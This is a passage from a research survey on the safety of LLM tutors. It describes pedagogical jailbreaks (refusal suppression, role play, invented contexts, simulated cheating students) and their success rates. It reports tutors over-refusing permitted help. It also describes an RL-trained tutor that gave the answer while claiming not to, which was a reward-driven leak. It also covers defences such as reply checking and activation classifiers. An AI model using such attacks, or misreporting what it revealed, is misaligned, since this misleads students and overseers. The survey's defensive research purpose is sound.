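|---|---|---|
| Determinant only | 0 | Teach the characteristic polynomial |
| Determinant and characteristic polynomial | 0 | Teach the eigenvalue |
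| All three | 1 | Give the answer, 5 and 2 |

With the first student, the tutor might ask what happens to the determinant when $\lambda$ is subtracted from the diagonal. Going over determinants again would repeat what the student already knows, and starting with eigenvalues would skip a step. With the third student, withholding the answer is unhelpful.

The same question and the same reply can therefore be safe for one student and unsafe for another. In ordinary safety alignment, by contrast, a request for help with a bank robbery is harmful whoever sends it. A filter that reads only the question and the reply cannot tell the safe case from the unsafe one, and a model's internal harmfulness feature probably wouldn't help either.

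The definition treats mastery as all or nothing, so it cannot describe a student who half understands determinants. Zhao, Yu and colleagues also note that strict prerequisites suit linear algebra better than subjects such as philosophy. Before anyone can apply the definition, they have to find out what each student knows.

### Fourteen models under pedagogical jailbreaks

A pedagogical jailbreak is a prompt that a student writes to make a tutor give the answer instead of teaching. To test resistance to such prompts, Zhao, Yu and colleagues built a graph of 211 concepts and selected 1,786 linear algebra problems of medium difficulty. They combined each problem with every consistent state of the student's knowledge, which gave 9,087 student-question pairs. They tested 14 models on a random sample of 200 pairs and ran the test three times.

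A system prompt told each model to act as a tutor, listed what the student did and didn't know, and allowed a direct answer only after mastery. The models did not have to work out what the student knew, so the test was easier than real tutoring in that respect.

The researchers adapted two known types of jailbreak. Refusal suppression forbids the model from declining, asking questions or giving partial guidance. Role play tells the model to act as a character whose only job is to produce final answers, and presents the user as a teacher testing it.

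They calculated three scores. Safety is how often the model withheld the answer from students with a gap in their knowledge. Helpfulness is how often it gave a solution to students without a gap. Pedagogy is how often it asked about a concept the student was missing, counting only the replies that withheld the answer from a student with a gap. The table gives the results for six of the models, in percent.

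| Model | Safety, no attack | Safety, refusal suppression | Safety, role play | Helpfulness, no attack | Pedagogy, no attack | Pedagogy, role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 74.4 | 100 | 96.4 | 88.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.9 | 91.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 | 84.5 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.8 | 31.6 | 24.2 | 99.4 | 79.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 | 78.6 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
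| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 98.3 | 80.6 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-80B | 99.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 70.3 | 0 |

GPT-5's safety held up best, falling from 91% to 74% at worst, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 94% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 99% to 4%. Elsewhere the paper reports GPT-5's safety without an attack as 100%, so its fall may have been larger. Other developers had fine-tuned three of the 14 models for teaching, and none of these three combined high safety with high helpfulness.

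The pedagogy scores can be misleading because they leave out every student who was given the answer. Under role play, Opus 4.5's pedagogy score rose slightly, but the share of all students with a gap who got a suitable question fell from about 74% to 20%. That share is the pedagogy score multiplied by the safety score.

Some of the high safety scores without an attack came from over-refusal. Qwen3-80B gave the answer to 0.7% of the students who had a gap and 1.1% of those who had none. Under role play, it gave the answer to nearly everyone in both groups. In both conditions, it hardly used the information about the student to decide when to help. Without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 also withheld answers from most of the students who should have received them.

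The two main explanations for ordinary jailbreaks are mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. In these tests, writing the request in Base64, which exploits mismatched generalisation, rarely worked. Attacks that create competing objectives were much more successful. Zhao, Yu and colleagues suggest this is because general safety training targets toxic or dangerous content, not the rules of teaching. In a further test, restricting the form of the reply cut Opus 4.5's safety to 6.3%, lower than under role play.

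A student can also claim to know the material. This claim lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety from 93.6% to 73.9% but left Opus 4.5 almost unchanged at 93.7%. The role-play prompt includes a similar claim, that the supposed teacher already knows the concepts, but most of that prompt's effect must come from its other parts. As a protection, the researchers propose deciding in a separate step whether the student has mastered the material.

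### Persistent students

All of these models date from 2025, and the test covered a single reply. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, studied longer conversations. They gave each tutor a school mathematics problem with its solution and told it not to reveal the answer. A second model played a student trying to get it.

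The simulated student was bad at cheating. With Qwen2.5 32B as the tutor, the student solved the problem itself in 75% of conversations, often by following the tutor's hints, and the tutor leaked the answer in only 4%. Fine-tuning the student model on conversations full of attacks raised the same tutor's leak rate to 70%. An evaluation whose simulated student cooperates or attacks only weakly can therefore make a tutor look far safer than it is.

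Zhao, Knežević and Käser also compared six kinds of prompt. The most effective kind used a made-up context in which revealing the answer seemed necessary for learning, and got tutors to leak the answer in 74% of conversations on average. Emotional pressure was the least effective, at 47%, and took longer to work.

GPT-5 withheld final answers much more reliably than the open models, though some of its hints gave too much away. The main measure looked only for the final answer, so it would miss such hints. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage more broadly, also counting cases where the tutor reveals the decisive calculation or narrows the problem so much that the student has no key step left to work out.

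*SIT-Eval* (October 2026) checks each turn of a tutoring conversation against a set of teaching rules. On 100 mathematics problems, with another model as judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. Models did particularly badly on the rule about ambiguous messages, asking students for clarification only 11% of the time on average and usually guessing instead. These models are also from 2025, so it remains unclear how well the best models of late 2026 resist pedagogical jailbreaks.

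### Harms beyond giving the answer

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) defines tutor safety more broadly, as promoting real learning while avoiding help that undermines a student's effort, judgement, independence or honesty. In its example, a student who has to solve $3x+5=20$ asks whether $x=2$. A safe tutor would suggest substituting 2 into the equation to check. An unsafe tutor would say that $x=5$ and write out the derivation, which is correct and clear but leaves the student nothing to do.

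The benchmark divides harms into 11 categories with 48 subtypes. Some concern thinking, such as memorising a procedure without understanding it. Others concern motivation, academic honesty, misleading information, or explanations that don't suit the student's level. The benchmark covers mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. Three models judged each reply, and the majority decided whether it was harmful.

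The paper's headline result is that pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in long conversations. These figures cover only one of the 11 categories, the relationship between student and tutor, which includes excessive trust in the AI, loss of independence and emotional attachment. Unsurprisingly, such problems rarely show up in a single reply. The average harm rate across all categories rose much less, by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics.

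Even this smaller rise may not be due to length alone. The long conversations used different questions, and the researchers wrote them with the method behind Crescendo, so that each student message pushed the tutor further towards a particular harm. Some harms became rarer. The rate of misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. In mathematics, the average rate at which the ten open models weakened a student's ability to justify and check knowledge fell from about 68% to 26%.

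The rates are high almost everywhere. In single exchanges, the open models often exceeded 60% in most categories. Larger models were not reliably safer. Qwen2.5 72B did better than the 7-billion-parameter version in 17 of 33 combinations of subject and category, and worse in 14. GPT-5 mini did much better than the open models on several harms in single exchanges, but in long physics conversations 97.8% of its replies in the motivation category counted as harmful. Two doctoral students with teaching experience largely agreed with the automatic labels. But Hazra and colleagues wrote and filtered the questions to provoke bad teaching, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary student would encounter it.

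*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests both teaching quality and resistance to harmful requests. In each of the 2,636 teaching questions, a model must pick out all the good responses to a student. The wrong options show incompetence, offensiveness or laziness, categories based on earlier research into how college teachers misbehave. The 14 models had the highest average error rate, 44.7%, when a student needed emotional support, and the lowest, 24.4%, when recommending a personal study plan.

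The other part has 801 jailbreaks, each of which assigns the model the role of a teacher whose misguided belief seems to justify the request. Some are requests for conventional harmful help, like those in EduHarm, another education benchmark. Others are requests for help with cheating, such as ghost-writing an essay, inventing data or answering questions during an exam. The attack success rate was above 40% for 13 of the 14 models and above 70% for five. The models were weakest against requests involving academic misconduct. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the rates themselves are out of date.

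Jiang and colleagues also graded the refusals. In an educational refusal, the model declines firmly and teaches the student something by explaining the real risk or ethical principle. Claude 3.7, the safest model, had an educational refusal rate of 64.5%, compared with 14.5% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers report that models with more educational refusals had much lower attack success rates. Part of this link may be automatic, since a reply that helps with cheating can't also be an educational refusal. The grading is still useful for tutors, because a bare refusal to write an essay doesn't help the student write it.

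### Is "unsafe" the right word?

Using "unsafe" for both a correct answer to an algebra problem and instructions for making a weapon seems to stretch the word. Many textbooks print the answers at the back. The harm is a missed chance to learn, it falls mainly on the student who asked, and a later lesson can often repair it. Withholding the answer also achieves less than withholding dangerous information, because the student can paste the problem into another chatbot. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) acknowledges this and aims only to make guided work the easiest option.

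Zhao, Yu and colleagues argue that a general assistant succeeds by solving the user's problem, whereas a tutor should leave the student able to solve the next one alone. They say direct answers can erode skills and create false confidence, and they treat preventing these harms as a separate part of safety, in addition to the usual protection against hate speech or criminal advice. Hazra and colleagues argue that the main danger of a tutor is a gradual loss of learning, which tests for toxic content can't detect.

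*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) extends the argument to a tutor that corrects a student's mistake and then backs down when the student insists. The student might claim that the class notes agree, or ask not to be told that the answer is wrong. The paper recommends that developers measure this behavior before they deploy a tutor.

The findings of Bastani and colleagues add what may be a better reason. Students who had learned less did not notice, so they could not be expected to protect themselves, and many users of AI tutors are children. The vocabulary of safety research also fits, since tutors face jailbreaks and can over-refuse. But a single score for pedagogical safety and content safety would be misleading, because a tutor could do well by withholding algebra answers and still mishandle a conversation about self-harm. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) uses these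 terms to keep the two separate.

A harder problem is that these benchmarks grade replies without measuring whether anyone learns. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured learning in 2,383 adults who took practice tests for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The AI tutors included models released in 2026. After an hour of AI tutoring, students improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who had watched unrelated videos, and by about as much as students with human tutors. Some models that did poorly on the study's measures of good teaching still produced gains similar to those of human tutors. The participants were paid adults, who may have been less tempted to copy than teenagers trying to finish their homework. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a low score for teaching style as proof that a tutor harms its students.

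## Does training a model to teach make it better at withholding answers?

Training a model to teach usually makes it give away fewer answers to cooperative students. There is much less evidence that it helps against students determined to get the answer. In the closest comparison, a tutor trained with reinforcement learning gave in to a persistent simulated student as often as the model it started from, though it took longer.

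### Learning from tutoring conversations

A model can learn to teach by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations in which a teacher guides a student. Few such conversations are public, partly because recording real lessons raises privacy concerns. For *MathDial*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) therefore had 91 people with teaching experience tutor a language model that played the student. Each conversation started from a GSM8K word problem and a wrong solution. To find plausible mistakes, they had ChatGPT attempt each problem 50 times and chose its most frequent wrong answer.

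Before writing a message, the teacher had to choose a type of move. Some moves focus the student on the next step, and others probe the student's understanding, for example by asking why two numbers should be added. Telling, which reveals part of the method or the answer, was the least common type, but teachers used it more as a conversation went on and the student got stuck. A model trained on these 2,861 conversations may therefore learn to reveal more to a student who stays stuck. That is often good teaching, but a student could exploit it by pretending to be stuck.

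Macina and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, which has only 780 million parameters, and had it tutor the simulated student. The table shows how often the student reached the right answer within ten turns and how often the tutor revealed it first.

| Tutor | Student reaches the answer | Tutor reveals it first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with a prompt | 53% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 39% | 4% |
| Always asks for the next step | 25% | 0% |
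| Human teachers | 82% | 4% |

Fine-tuning reduced answer leakage to the level of human teachers, but the student succeeded less often than with ChatGPT. The human teachers did well on both measures, so a tutor doesn't have to leak answers to be useful. The tutor that only asked for the next step had a perfect leakage score but helped the student least.

*SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human teachers with GPT-4, which played three roles. A "teacher" asked guiding questions, a "student" replied, and a "dean" corrected the teacher's messages before the student saw them. This produced 35,000 conversations. Five of the six types of student were weak in one respect, such as calculation or eagerness to learn, and the sixth was good at everything. None was trying to extract the answer.

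The researchers also added 22,000 single exchanges to train particular skills, including 2,000 in which the student asks something irrelevant and the teacher declines to answer. The trained model turned away 78% of irrelevant questions, compared with 43% without those examples. When the researchers left out the examples of correct student answers but kept the wrong ones, the share of correct answers the model recognised fell from 98% to 58%. The model had learned to find fault too readily, much as a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse too much.

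Training on teaching conversations alone also halved the model's own accuracy on GSM8K, from 62.4% to 31.2%. A second, smaller round of training on ordinary problems and solutions, with separate instructions for teaching and solving, brought it back to 60.6%. Mixing the two kinds of data in a single round resulted in only 15.9% accuracy.

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train tutors on 9,662 pairs of better and worse tutor messages, built from MathDial conversations. The paper describes the dataset as only half authentic because its students are simulated. Real data exist but are harder to use. *Beyond Direct Answering* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,512 questions that pupils aged 8 to 12 had asked a science chatbot in 14 Chinese schools, and kept 134 as high-value starting points.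 About half of its 797 training conversations were synthetic. The largest collection listed in the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) is TeachLM's, with 100,000 hours of real one-to-one tutoring.

### LearnLM: mixing teaching into general training

Google first fine-tuned a separate teaching model after Gemini's standard post-training. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that Google paid contractors to play students for this early work, but their conversations were too noisy to train on. Google's report *LearnLM* (2024) says the team then mixed its teaching data directly into Gemini's own SFT, reward-model and reinforcement learning stages, so that the model would learn to teach without losing its reasoning, factual accuracy or safety.

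Teaching data can conflict with the rest of the training mixture, because a tutor should often withhold answers that a chatbot should normally give. The team therefore started every teaching conversation with a system instruction that described the teaching style to follow, so that the model could learn to withhold answers only when instructed to. The instructions had to be specific, since the model learned to ignore vague ones that didn't help it predict the teacher's replies. SFT made the model somewhat better at following these instructions, and reinforcement learning from human preferences improved it much more.

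This method also suited schools and companies, which had told Google they wanted to be confident that a tutor would keep following an instruction such as "do not give away the answer", even if a student tried to get round it. But the main results are experts' preferences, which don't directly measure whether the model keeps following such instructions. Experts compared conversations in which educators had played students, and preferred LearnLM to the Gemini 1.5 Pro model it was based on by an average of 13% on the team's scale. The educators themselves had no clear preference. Some praised LearnLM for not simply giving answers, while one found it too reluctant to give them when the student needed them.

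Google has since built these teaching abilities into its main models. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to its competitors in 73.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The educators playing students again disagreed, ranking ChatGPT-4o as high as Gemini for helping them reach their goals. One said "a lazy student" would have loved ChatGPT-4o, but it was a poor tutor.

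Models that experts approved of could still be vulnerable to pedagogical jailbreaks. In the SHAPE tests, role play usually worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the three models fine-tuned for teaching was both safe and helpful.

LearnLM has also taught real students, in a trial with 165 pupils at British secondary schools reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Pupils it tutored were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than pupils with a human tutor. But seventeen human tutors supervised LearnLM and took responsibility for every interaction, so we can't tell from the trial how LearnLM on its own would have handled a pupil who kept demanding the answer.

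### Rewarding the tutor for what the student can do afterwards

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on its own conversations, whereas SFT uses conversations that someone else conducted. The tutor, Qwen2.5 7B, and the student, Llama 3.1 8B, discussed 10,000 mathematics problems, each of which the student could solve between 1% and 60% of the time without help. The student began some conversations with an attempted solution, and the tutor began the others.

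After each conversation, the student wrote $K=8$ complete solutions with the conversation still in view. If $s$ is the correct answer and $\hat s^{(k)}$ the answer in solution $k$, the reward for the student's success is the share it got right:

$$r_{\text{sol}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat s^{(k)}=s\big]$$

A tutor could maximise this by dictating the solution. To prevent that, a judge model read the conversation with two sets of instructions. One asked whether the tutor had revealed too much, and the other whether its messages were short, natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge applied each twice, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ was 1 only if all four verdicts were favourable, and otherwise 0. The total reward was

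$$r=r_{\text{sol}}+(r_{\text{ped}}-1)\,\lambda$$

so a conversation that failed any check lost $\lambda$. Suppose good teaching leads to correct solutions 60% of the time, and revealing the answer leads to them every time. Good teaching earns 0.6 and leaking earns $1-\lambda$, so leaking pays only if $\lambda$ is below 0.4. In general, leaking pays if it raises the student's success rate by more than $\lambda$. Above $\lambda=1$ it can never pay, as long as the judge notices it.

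For each problem, the researchers ran eight conversations and made the tutor's messages in the better-scoring ones more likely. A training run cost about $400 and needed no human labels. The table shows results on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family decided whether the tutor had leaked the answer. The gain is the rise in the student's success rate after the conversation, in percentage points.

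| Tutor | Gain | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda=0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda=1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda=1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| SFT on approved conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave the solution away in nearly nine conversations out of ten, despite an instruction in its prompt never to do so. A larger penalty generally reduced both leakage and the student's gain. But $\lambda=0.75$ gave less leakage than 1.0 or 1.25, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. Most of the trained tutors still beat the untrained model on both measures. SFT on conversations the judge had approved did worse on both, which suggests the training method mattered as well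 as the choice of examples.

The researchers also tried a stricter reward, which gave a conversation a fixed score of $-\lambda$ if it failed any check, however well the student did. With $\lambda=1$, leakage fell to 5.3% and the gain to 12.6 points. When they also removed the reward for the student's success, leakage fell only to 3.4%, and the gain fell to 7.6 points.

The gain doesn't measure learning in the ordinary sense. The student solved the same problem again while it could still see the conversation, so it could copy anything the tutor had revealed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of learning would come later and use different problems.

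One of the paper's examples of good teaching also shows how much a judge can miss. In the problem, someone means to square a number but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number was 81, so its square is 6,561. The tutor, trained with $\lambda=0.75$, said the answer was 81, said it was not giving the answer away, and then congratulated the student on working it out alone.

Learning to teach this way did little damage to general problem solving. The table compares the version trained with the stricter reward to two other methods that start from the same model. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and MATH500 is a set of harder mathematics problems.

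| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 77.9% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 86.1% | 73.6% |
| SFT on approved conversations | 79.3% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 78.0% | 87.0% | 76.4% |

The other versions may have lost more. On a separate tutoring benchmark, problem-solving accuracy fell from 87% to 79% with $\lambda=0.75$ and to 83% with $\lambda=1.25$. The researchers didn't test whether the training had weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests.

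### More realistic simulated students

A tutor trained with one simulated student may learn habits that suit only that student. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the student more. Its simulator tracks which concepts the student has mastered and gives each student a profile of five traits, including perseverance and attention. It plans what the student will do next, such as attempting a step, asking for help or going off task, before writing the student's message.

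The PEARL tutor is trained with eight rewards, including one for controlling leakage. Training standardises each reward separately before averaging them, so that none dominates just because its scores vary more. With equal weights, however, a tutor can still offset a leak by scoring well on the other seven. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward prevents this when $\lambda$ is above 1, provided that the judge detects the leak.

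PEARL raised the leakage-control score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 41.1 to 76.5 (higher is better). With only a tutoring prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 51.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.4, so much of the difference between tutors seems to come from the underlying model.

In *StudentSim*, Zhai and Gao (2026) went further and trained a separate simulator for each real student on that student's own data. They used one simulator to provide the reward for a chess tutor. Human experts rated this tutor as more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. A more realistic simulated student can therefore lead to a better tutor, but it may not try persistently to cheat.

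### Against a student who wants only the answer

Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested trained tutors against such a student on 240 GSM8K problems, 60 from each of four difficulty levels. Their six kinds of attack prompt were outright demands, emotional pressure, made-up contexts, wrong answers meant to provoke a correction, appeals to the tutor's goodwill, and requests reworded to seem reasonable.

To make the student better at cheating, the researchers ran conversations on 1,000 other problems, choosing one of the six techniques at random for each student message. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to write the student's side. In the tests, a program checked each tutor reply for the answer's digits, and a judge model decided whether each match was a real leak.

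The table shows the share of conversations in which each tutor leaked the answer. The last column is the average number of turns before a leak to the fine-tuned student, counting only conversations with a leak.

| Tutor | Student told to cheat | Student fine-tuned to cheat | Turns before a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 82% | 6.30 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 17% | 83% | 8.65 |
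| MathDial, SFT | 40% | 70% | 6.10 |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 70% | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 34% | 10.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4% | 70% | 10.78 |

The first two rows are the fairest test of training because they compare Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor with the Qwen model it was built from. Training delayed the leak by more than two turns but didn't prevent it. The delay could still be useful if real students gave up sooner than the simulated one. The study didn't test the models that the two SFT tutors were built from, so those tutors' 70% rates don't show that SFT works better.

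Ready-made prompts that simply demanded the answer succeeded in 80% of conversations with the trained tutor, compared with 77% for the untrained Qwen 7B and 6% for Qwen 32B.

A plausible explanation is that the trained tutor had never practised with a student like this. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' prompt told the student that it would be tested and that it was best to collaborate with the teacher. In simplified form, reinforcement learning changes the tutor's weights in the direction

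$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{h}d(h)\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\big[A(h,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $h$ is a conversation so far, $d(h)$ is how often training reaches it, and $A(h,a)$ is how much better than average the tutor's next message $a$ is. If the student never begs, lies or insists, $d(h)$ is zero for every conversation that contains such behaviour, so these conversations contribute nothing to training. The tutor can then resist pressure only if what it learned with cooperative students carries over. If it doesn't, that would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

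This explanation is an inference, and one result in the table fits it poorly. The student that was only told to cheat was often cooperative, yet the trained tutor leaked slightly more to it than the untrained model did. Lack of practice with determined students can't easily explain that, but other differences between the studies might. Zhao, Knežević and Käser put the answer in the tutor's prompt, where it is easy to repeat, whereas Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their tutor only the problem. The studies also used different problems, and one counted only final answers as leaks while the other also counted key steps.

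A better test would train two tutors identically, except that one would have cooperative students and the other would have students who try to extract the answer, and then compare the tutors against new attackers. Training the tutor and the cheating student together, as in self-play, would also keep the attacks changing.

The untrained Qwen 7B tutor was no safer in other subjects. The fine-tuned student got it to leak answers in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health, and in 88% of those about programming. In programming, the tutor often gave the solution away through steps that each looked like scaffolding. It began with proper guidance, moved on to an outline of the code and then to fragments, and finally joined the fragments into a working program.

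### Reasoning first, or checking the reply

The tutors' prompt already included warnings about begging, misleading questions and students who pretend to be stuck, so Zhao, Knežević and Käser tried two defences that change how the tutor produces a reply. In one, the tutor must reason about how to guide the student before writing its message. In the other, a second agent checks the message for the answer, and if it finds a leak, a third rewrites the message before the student sees it. The table shows leakage to the fine-tuned student.

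| Tutor | No defence | Reasoning first | Checking the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Both defences nearly eliminated leakage in three of the four models but were much less effective with Qwen 7B. The researchers suggest that a defence is limited by the model's ability to reason about its reply or repair a bad one. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama 8B is barely larger than Qwen 7B, and Qwen 72B leaked more than Qwen 32B without a defence. Results also varied by task, with reasoning cutting Qwen 7B's leakage from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions, but only to 41% on programming.

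The student had not practised against the checking agent, and the researchers didn't retrain the student to beat either defence. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that looked strong against a fixed attacker, so these rates may be too optimistic. The students were also all simulated, and real ones might be less persistent or find tricks that the six techniques don't cover.

Most of the tutors were small open models. Without either defence, GPT-5, the only closed model in the study, leaked the answer in just 4.58% of conversations, not counting hints that placed it in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. The study didn't measure the quality of hints, so we don't know whether the defended tutors still taught well or had become vague. The researchers applied the defences only to general models with a tutoring prompt, so it's also unknown whether reasoning first would protect a tutor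 already trained to teach. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues let some of their trained tutors plan privately before replying, and with $\lambda=1.5$ this slightly increased leakage to a cooperative student, from 5.4% to 7.4%.

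## How can a tutor be protected without making it a worse teacher?

Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested two defences for a tutor, reasoning first and checking the reply. Other designs block harmful requests or control when the tutor may give an answer. All of these defences can also hinder a student with an honest question.

### Detecting harmful requests inside the model

Yi and colleagues built EduHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that a school or university might see. Typical ones ask for a fake peer review or for ways to hide that an AI wrote a paper. The team began with rules based on the policies of organisations such as UNESCO, and refined them into 29 rules for five settings: teaching, learning, administration, assessment and research. For each rule, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 40 requests that break it, half blunt and half phrased as leading questions. Reviewers removed the unclear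 and repetitive ones. Each remaining request got a harmless counterpart with the same educational purpose, which gave 522 pairs for training and 348 for testing.

Yi and colleagues' three-stage defence relies on the harmfulness signal at the last token of the request, which usually survives fine-tuning. But jailbreaks can weaken this signal. PAIR, for example, rewrites the request at greater length, and its successful attacks looked harmless at that token. The researchers think the extra text draws the model's attention away from the harmful part.

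The first stage therefore damps the tokens that most affect the model's willingness to comply. Let $y$ be a stock reply in which the model agrees to help, and $x_i$ the numbers that represent token $i$ at the input. Each token gets a score $a_i$, and the highest-scoring tokens are scaled down:

$$a_i=\big\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P_\theta(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big\|_2,\qquad x_i'=\beta x_i$$

For Qwen3-8B, the method multiplies the 20% of tokens with the highest scores by $\beta=0.1$. The score has no sign, so it can also pick tokens that make agreement less likely, including the harmful words themselves. Still, removing this stage raised attack success by at least 10%. The paper's account of $\beta$ is inconsistent. The formula implies that $\beta=1$ changes nothing, but the paper reports that this setting makes the model answer noticeably fewer harmless requests.

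In the second stage, simple classifiers at three layers each give the request a score for refusing and a score for complying. The framework averages the differences between them:

$$p_{\text{refuse}}=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\big(z^{l}_{\text{refuse}}-z^{l}_{\text{comply}}\big)\Big)$$

If the differences at the three layers were 3, −1 and 1, the average would be 1 and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ would be about 0.73. Yi and colleagues trained these classifiers on only 100 pairs.

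The third stage sends requests above a threshold through an edited version of one layer, and all others through the original. Yi and colleagues trained the edited layer on 100 harmful requests with safe replies. The model writes its own refusal, which can be more useful to a student than a fixed message. The protected model declined to write a research abstract with false conclusions and offered to help find real studies. When asked for a fake peer review, it began by agreeing, then declined on the grounds that it wasn't qualified.

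The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The average covers plain EduHarm requests and eight jailbreaks, including Cipher, which encodes the request. SmoothLLM compares the replies the model gives to altered copies of the prompt, and SelfReminder adds a safety reminder.

| Defence | Average attack success | Attack success with Cipher | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
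| None | 76.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 7.53 |
| Adding the refusal direction | 30.4% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 7.30 |
| SmoothLLM | 26.2% | 54.6% | 94.0% | 5.84 |
| SelfReminder | 49.7% | 100% | 53.2% | 5.10 |
| Three-stage framework | 11.2% | 36.2% | 93.7% | 6.95 |

According to the paper's text, the framework stopped every attack by Cipher and by RandomSearch, which optimises a suffix. But the paper's table lists 36.2% for Cipher and 13.6% for RandomSearch, and the reported average matches only the table's figures.

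The framework has the best balance here, but it made the model refuse about six more in every hundred harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The tables don't include its refusal rate on EduHarm's own harmless requests, which are closer to what a tutor would receive. The framework also made each token take 41% to 54% longer to generate, depending on the model.

The method did worst on InnoSpark-7B, the only model tested that its developers had specialised for education. Average attack success across plain requests and five jailbreaks fell from 77.6% to 35.6% on that model, and from 66.7% to 17.7% on Llama 3.2 3B. Simply adding the refusal direction instead lowered Llama's rate to 14.9%, but caused a few more needless refusals.

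The classifiers are a possible weak point. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers on models' activations and got at least 98% accuracy on data like the training data. But on HarmBench, an unfamiliar dataset, a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B caught only 29% of harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of AdvBench requests but kept the sentence structure, it still flagged 79% of the harmless results, apparently because it had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

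EduHarm's pairs should make that shortcut harder to learn, because both requests in a pair have the same purpose. The XSTest result also suggests that alarming words alone rarely trigger the framework. But the training and test requests came from the same 29 rules and the same model, so good results on EduHarm don't show that the classifiers would recognise other kinds of harm.

### MetaDefense and fine-tuned models

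MetaDefense trains the model to judge requests and replies itself. Before replying, the model predicts whether the request is "harmful" or "harmless", and a harmful verdict triggers a fixed refusal. During the reply, it repeats the check on what it has written so far. The number of tokens before the next check is

$$k=\gamma\,P_\theta(\text{harmless})$$

*MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) has the model check for harm before it replies and again as it writes. The more confident the model is of harmlessness, the longer it writes between checks. With $\gamma=32$, a model that is 75% sure writes 24 tokens before checking again. The paper found that the check before the reply provided most of the protection. After Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on data with 10% harmful examples, role-play attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time with MetaDefense, compared with 58.9% after ordinary safety training. A separate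 classifier reduced this to 0.9% but doubled the memory needed.

Yi and colleagues compared MetaDefense with their own framework on Qwen3-8B after training the model to classify news. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates.

| Defence | Harmless data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Task accuracy, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 42.0% | 50.1% | 87.6% |
| MetaDefense | 8.1% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 80.5% |
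| Three-stage framework | 1.7% | 14.9% | 16.7% | 88.5% |

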